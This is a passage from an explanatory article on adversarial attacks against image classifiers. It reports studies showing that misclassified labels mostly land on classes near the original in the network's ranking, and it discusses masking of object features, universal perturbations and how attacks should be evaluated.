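Two classes can also look similar to the network without being similar in meaning. In one of the DeepFool examples, GoogLeNet confused brain coral with jackfruit, a large fruit with a knobbly rind. Their semantic similarity is only 0.46, but their visual similarity is 0.23, which is high for two ImageNet classes, and the wrong label was already in second place before the attack. Brain coral can therefore be close to the original class when the photograph shows a similar surface. Backgrounds also affect visual similarity. "Yurt" and "alp" have a visual similarity of 0.137, and Mopuri and colleagues point to the sky and landscape in both sets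 of photographs.

### Where transferred errors land in the ImageNet hierarchy

Ozbulak and colleagues counted the most individual wrong labels. They started with 19,025 validation photographs that seven networks, including two vision transformers, all classified correctly. From these they collected 289,244 adversarial examples that were computed on one network and also fooled another. PGD produced 173,549 of them and CW produced 115,695.

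In 71.1 percent of cases, the new label was already among the fooled network's top five classes for the clean photograph. The correct class ranked first, so a wrong label drawn at random would be one of the other four about 0.4 percent of the time. The new label had ranked second or third in 59.6 percent of cases. The top-five share was similar for the two attacks, at 71.5 percent for PGD and 70.5 percent for CW.

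Ozbulak and colleagues also used the WordNet hierarchy to check whether the new label stayed in the same broad group as the old one. The last column of the table gives the share that would stay in the same group if the wrong label were random.

| Original group | Classes | New label in the same group (%) | Random wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0 | 40.9 |
| Artefacts | 522 | 89.3 | 52.2 |
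| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6 | 12.9 |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4 | 5.8 |
| Buildings | 14 | 19.3 | 1.3 |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

For CW alone, 90.6 percent of the organism examples stayed among the organisms. This is weak evidence against brain coral, because a coral is an animal and a dog that becomes a brain coral also stays in the group. The rows for canines and artefacts are more useful, since at most 15.4 percent of the canine examples and 10.7 percent of the artefact examples can have become brain coral. Universal perturbations, by contrast, made VGG16 classify over 90 percent of all images as brain coral. At most 10 percent of the organism examples can have become chain mail, doormats or window screens, even if those classes received every example that left the group.

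Mechanisms are an exception, because their wrong labels almost never stayed in the same WordNet group. Yet 63.8 percent of those labels had been among the network's top five predictions before the attack. WordNet groups things by what they are, and two mechanisms may look nothing alike. The network's ranking predicts the wrong label better than the WordNet group does.

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) made these examples in a way that favours labels close to the original class. They aimed each attack at a randomly chosen class on the source network, checked the other six networks after every step, and kept the smallest perturbation that changed a label. So even PGD, which normally uses its whole perturbation budget, worked much like an attack that looks for the smallest change.

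Random noise or a change of contrast, within the same limit of 38 steps out of 255, was also enough to change the label of about half of the photographs on at least one network. Photographs this close to a boundary between classes would tend to cross it under almost any disturbance, so the 71 percent may overstate how often a stronger attack, or an attack on photographs that are harder to misclassify, produces a label close to the original class.

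Networks trained to resist attacks show a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) ran an improved version of PGD on 19 such networks and found that the errors fell mainly within pairs of classes. Some pairs are related in meaning, such as cat and dog or car and truck, and others share a background, such as plane and ship. *One-Index Vector Quantization Based Adversarial Attack on Image Classification* (2024) reports the same for a very different attack, which easily made classifiers confuse cats and dogs but hardly ever made them label cats as cars.

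Schwinn and colleagues describe their result as misclassification towards a limited number of classes, but the errors in their data go in both directions, with cats classified as dogs about as often as dogs are classified as cats. This differs from the pattern expected of a dominant label, where images from many classes would be given that label but few images from its own class would be given other labels.

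### Why the two PGD results agree

Mopuri and colleagues measured how far the original label fell in rank, and the area they report suggests that PGD does drastic damage. Ozbulak and colleagues instead looked at where the new label had ranked before the attack, and their counts suggest that PGD mostly leads to plausible mistakes.

*FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) measured both for the same attacks. The table gives the average of each measure over the images that ResNet-152 misclassified, with perturbations kept to a small limit of 4 out of 255.

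| Attack | Fooling rate (%) | Old rank of the new label | New rank of the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, usual loss | 99.5 | 20.6 | 247.2 |
| PGD, gap to the best rival | 99.6 | 5.1 | 21.8 |
| PGD, aimed at the least likely class | 88.2 | 593.6 | 89.6 |
| FDA | 97.7 | 412.5 | 380.0 |

With the usual loss, the new label had ranked 21st on average before the attack, and the original label fell to about 247th. Both results can therefore be right. A few extreme cases can inflate an average, so the typical new label probably started higher than 21st. Even with an average of 21st, at most about 4 percent of the new labels can have started at 500th or lower.

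The loss function helps to explain the pattern. For the usual loss, L = −log p(y), the effect of a small change in each logit is

change in L per unit of z(j) = p(j), for a wrong class j

change in L per unit of z(y) = −[1 − p(y)], for the correct class y

Suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.90 for beagle, 0.09 for foxhound and 0.00001 for brain coral. Raising the foxhound logit slightly then increases the loss 9,000 times as much as raising the coral logit by the same amount. Even if pixel changes moved the coral logit three times as easily, the attack would still favour foxhound. Once foxhound is the top class and p(beagle) is close to zero, the second formula is almost −1, so lowering the beagle logit still increases the loss. The attack keeps lowering it until the steps or the budget run out.

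A universal perturbation can't exploit this in the same way, because the runner-up class is different for every photograph. Foxhound may be the best wrong label for the beagle, but it's useless for a teapot. Plausibly, the pulls toward these different classes mostly cancel out over thousands of images, leaving the few features that work on nearly all of those images.

Ganeshan and colleagues also found that the network's deep-layer features retain much of the original picture after an attack. When they reconstructed images from these features, the results looked remarkably like the reconstructions from the clean photographs, even when PGD targeted the least likely class.

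Their own attack, FDA, is designed to destroy that information. At every layer, it weakens above-average activations and strengthens below-average ones. The new labels had originally ranked 412th on average, fairly close to the 501st expected for a random wrong label. So a perturbation computed for a single image can also produce distant labels if its objective is designed for that. Ganeshan and colleagues don't report whether these labels are concentrated in a few classes, and they could just as well be scattered over the whole list.

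### A negative of the object

An attacker can change a label by adding evidence for a wrong class, which Menn and colleagues call generation, or by removing evidence for the right one, which they call masking. They found masking in the perturbations from untargeted attacks.

A perturbation computed on one network looks like static. Menn and colleagues reasoned that the noise in it differs between networks, while the useful part should be much the same. They therefore averaged perturbations over 270 networks, using 10 copies of each photograph with different faint noise added. The average showed a recognisable outline of the original object, such as a shark or a frog, with light and dark reversed.

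To test this, they flipped the signs back, amplified the averaged perturbations and showed people the results without the photographs. Participants chose from 20 classes and identified the original object 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. VGG16's accuracy was 56.0 percent on the averaged perturbations but only 5.5 percent on those from a single network.

Adding a faint negative lowers the contrast of the features that the network uses. If w is the direction in pixel space that raises the score of the correct class, then

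w · (x + v) = w · x + w · v

and the second term is negative when v is a reversed copy of those features. The score drops, though the object still looks the same to a person.

In the later paper *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the part of the perturbation that covers the object causes most of the attack's effect. They applied either that part or the rest, again changing each affected pixel value by 0.02. The range in each row covers three attacks.

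| Perturbed area | Average accuracy of four networks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8 |
| Background only | 60.6–69.0 |
| Object only | 32.2–37.0 |

The objects covered somewhat less area than the backgrounds, so size doesn't explain the difference. The difference also conflicts with the explanation for universal perturbations, in which a faint pattern dominates the classification by covering the whole frame. The averaged perturbations depend on where the object is.

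Masking would explain why the wrong label is so often a related class. If a perturbation weakens whatever distinguishes a cab from other vehicles, the wheels, windows and road are still there, and they fit an ambulance almost as well. The testing networks did misclassify a cab as an ambulance. In other examples, a wallet was misclassified as a mailbag and a tree frog as an African chameleon. These are single pictures, however, and the accuracy figures don't show which wrong labels appeared.

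In these examples, the network labels the perturbed image with the next best description of the same picture. If it had a fixed fallback class and treated images with evidence removed like white noise, the perturbation should have sent them to that class instead. A fallback might still appear if an attack removed the evidence for every class, which masking one object doesn't do.

Averaging over 270 networks may make masking look more important than it is for any single network. Dominant labels differ between networks, so a push towards brain coral on one and towards bubbles on another would largely disappear from the average. Menn and colleagues still found masking when they averaged perturbations from attacks that don't use gradients, but they say other factors may also contribute to the errors.

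Targeted attacks instead generated features of the target class. A perturbation that changed the label from Siamese cat to tiger made the cat's fur more orange and its stripes stronger. The experiment used closely related pairs because different networks change, say, a car into a snake in different ways, and these changes cancel out when averaged.

### What to expect from each kind of attack

*Almost for Free* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that, unlike these image-specific attacks, optimises one small image filter on 1,000 examples and shares it across images. On a ResNet, "window screen" made up 39.1 percent of the wrong labels when the filter's effect was weak. When the effect was stronger, the most frequent wrong label was "swing", at 20.1 percent, and the two lists of the five most frequent labels had no class in common. Here again, the wrong labels concentrate when many images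 share one change, and which labels are most frequent depends on the strength of that change.

| Kind of attack | Objective | Wrong labels to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change (DeepFool, CW) | Leave the correct class by the shortest route | The second or third choice for that photograph |
| Fixed budget, untargeted (PGD) | Lower the probability of the correct class | Usually a class near the top, while the original label falls far |
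| Targeted, same network | Raise one chosen class | The chosen class, however unrelated |
| Targeted, transferred to another network | The same, on the source network | If the target fails, often one of the second network's top five |
| Feature disruption (FDA) | Upset the activations in every layer | Distant classes; nobody has measured their concentration |
| One optimised filter for all images | Change as many labels as possible | A few frequent classes, which vary with strength |
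| Universal, untargeted | Change most labels with one perturbation | Often one or a few dominant classes, which vary with the network and method |
| Unoptimised pattern (Perlin noise) | None | Mostly scattered, with some drift towards classes such as brain coral |

Fooling rate can't distinguish most of these rows. On VGG-16, Ganeshan and colleagues measured a fooling rate of 99.9 percent both for PGD with the usual loss and for PGD with the gap to the best rival as its loss. The original label fell to 308th place on average with the first loss and to 29th with the second. The version aimed at the least likely class had the lowest fooling rate, 93.8 percent, but its new labels came from furthest down the list, from 540th place on average.

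The fooling rate also doesn't show which errors a defence prevents. A defence that cuts the rate from 90 to 60 percent may have stopped dogs from being classified as corals, or only beagles from being classified as foxhounds. Researchers already have the predicted labels when they calculate a fooling rate, so publishing the most frequent wrong labels and their ranks on the original images would take almost no extra work.

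Ozbulak and colleagues question whether an attack should count as successful when it makes a model mistake one brown dog for another. For a dog classifier it probably should, and in other uses the nearest class can be the dangerous one. For example, an app that confuses an edible mushroom with a poisonous lookalike makes an error that is small by every measure of similarity but could harm the user. A test for such an app should therefore list the harmful confusions and include attacks that try to cause them.

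For targeted tests without such a list, *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) proposes using language models to estimate how similar each class name is to the original class's name. The tester then targets the most and least similar classes, giving an easy and a hard case for the same photograph.
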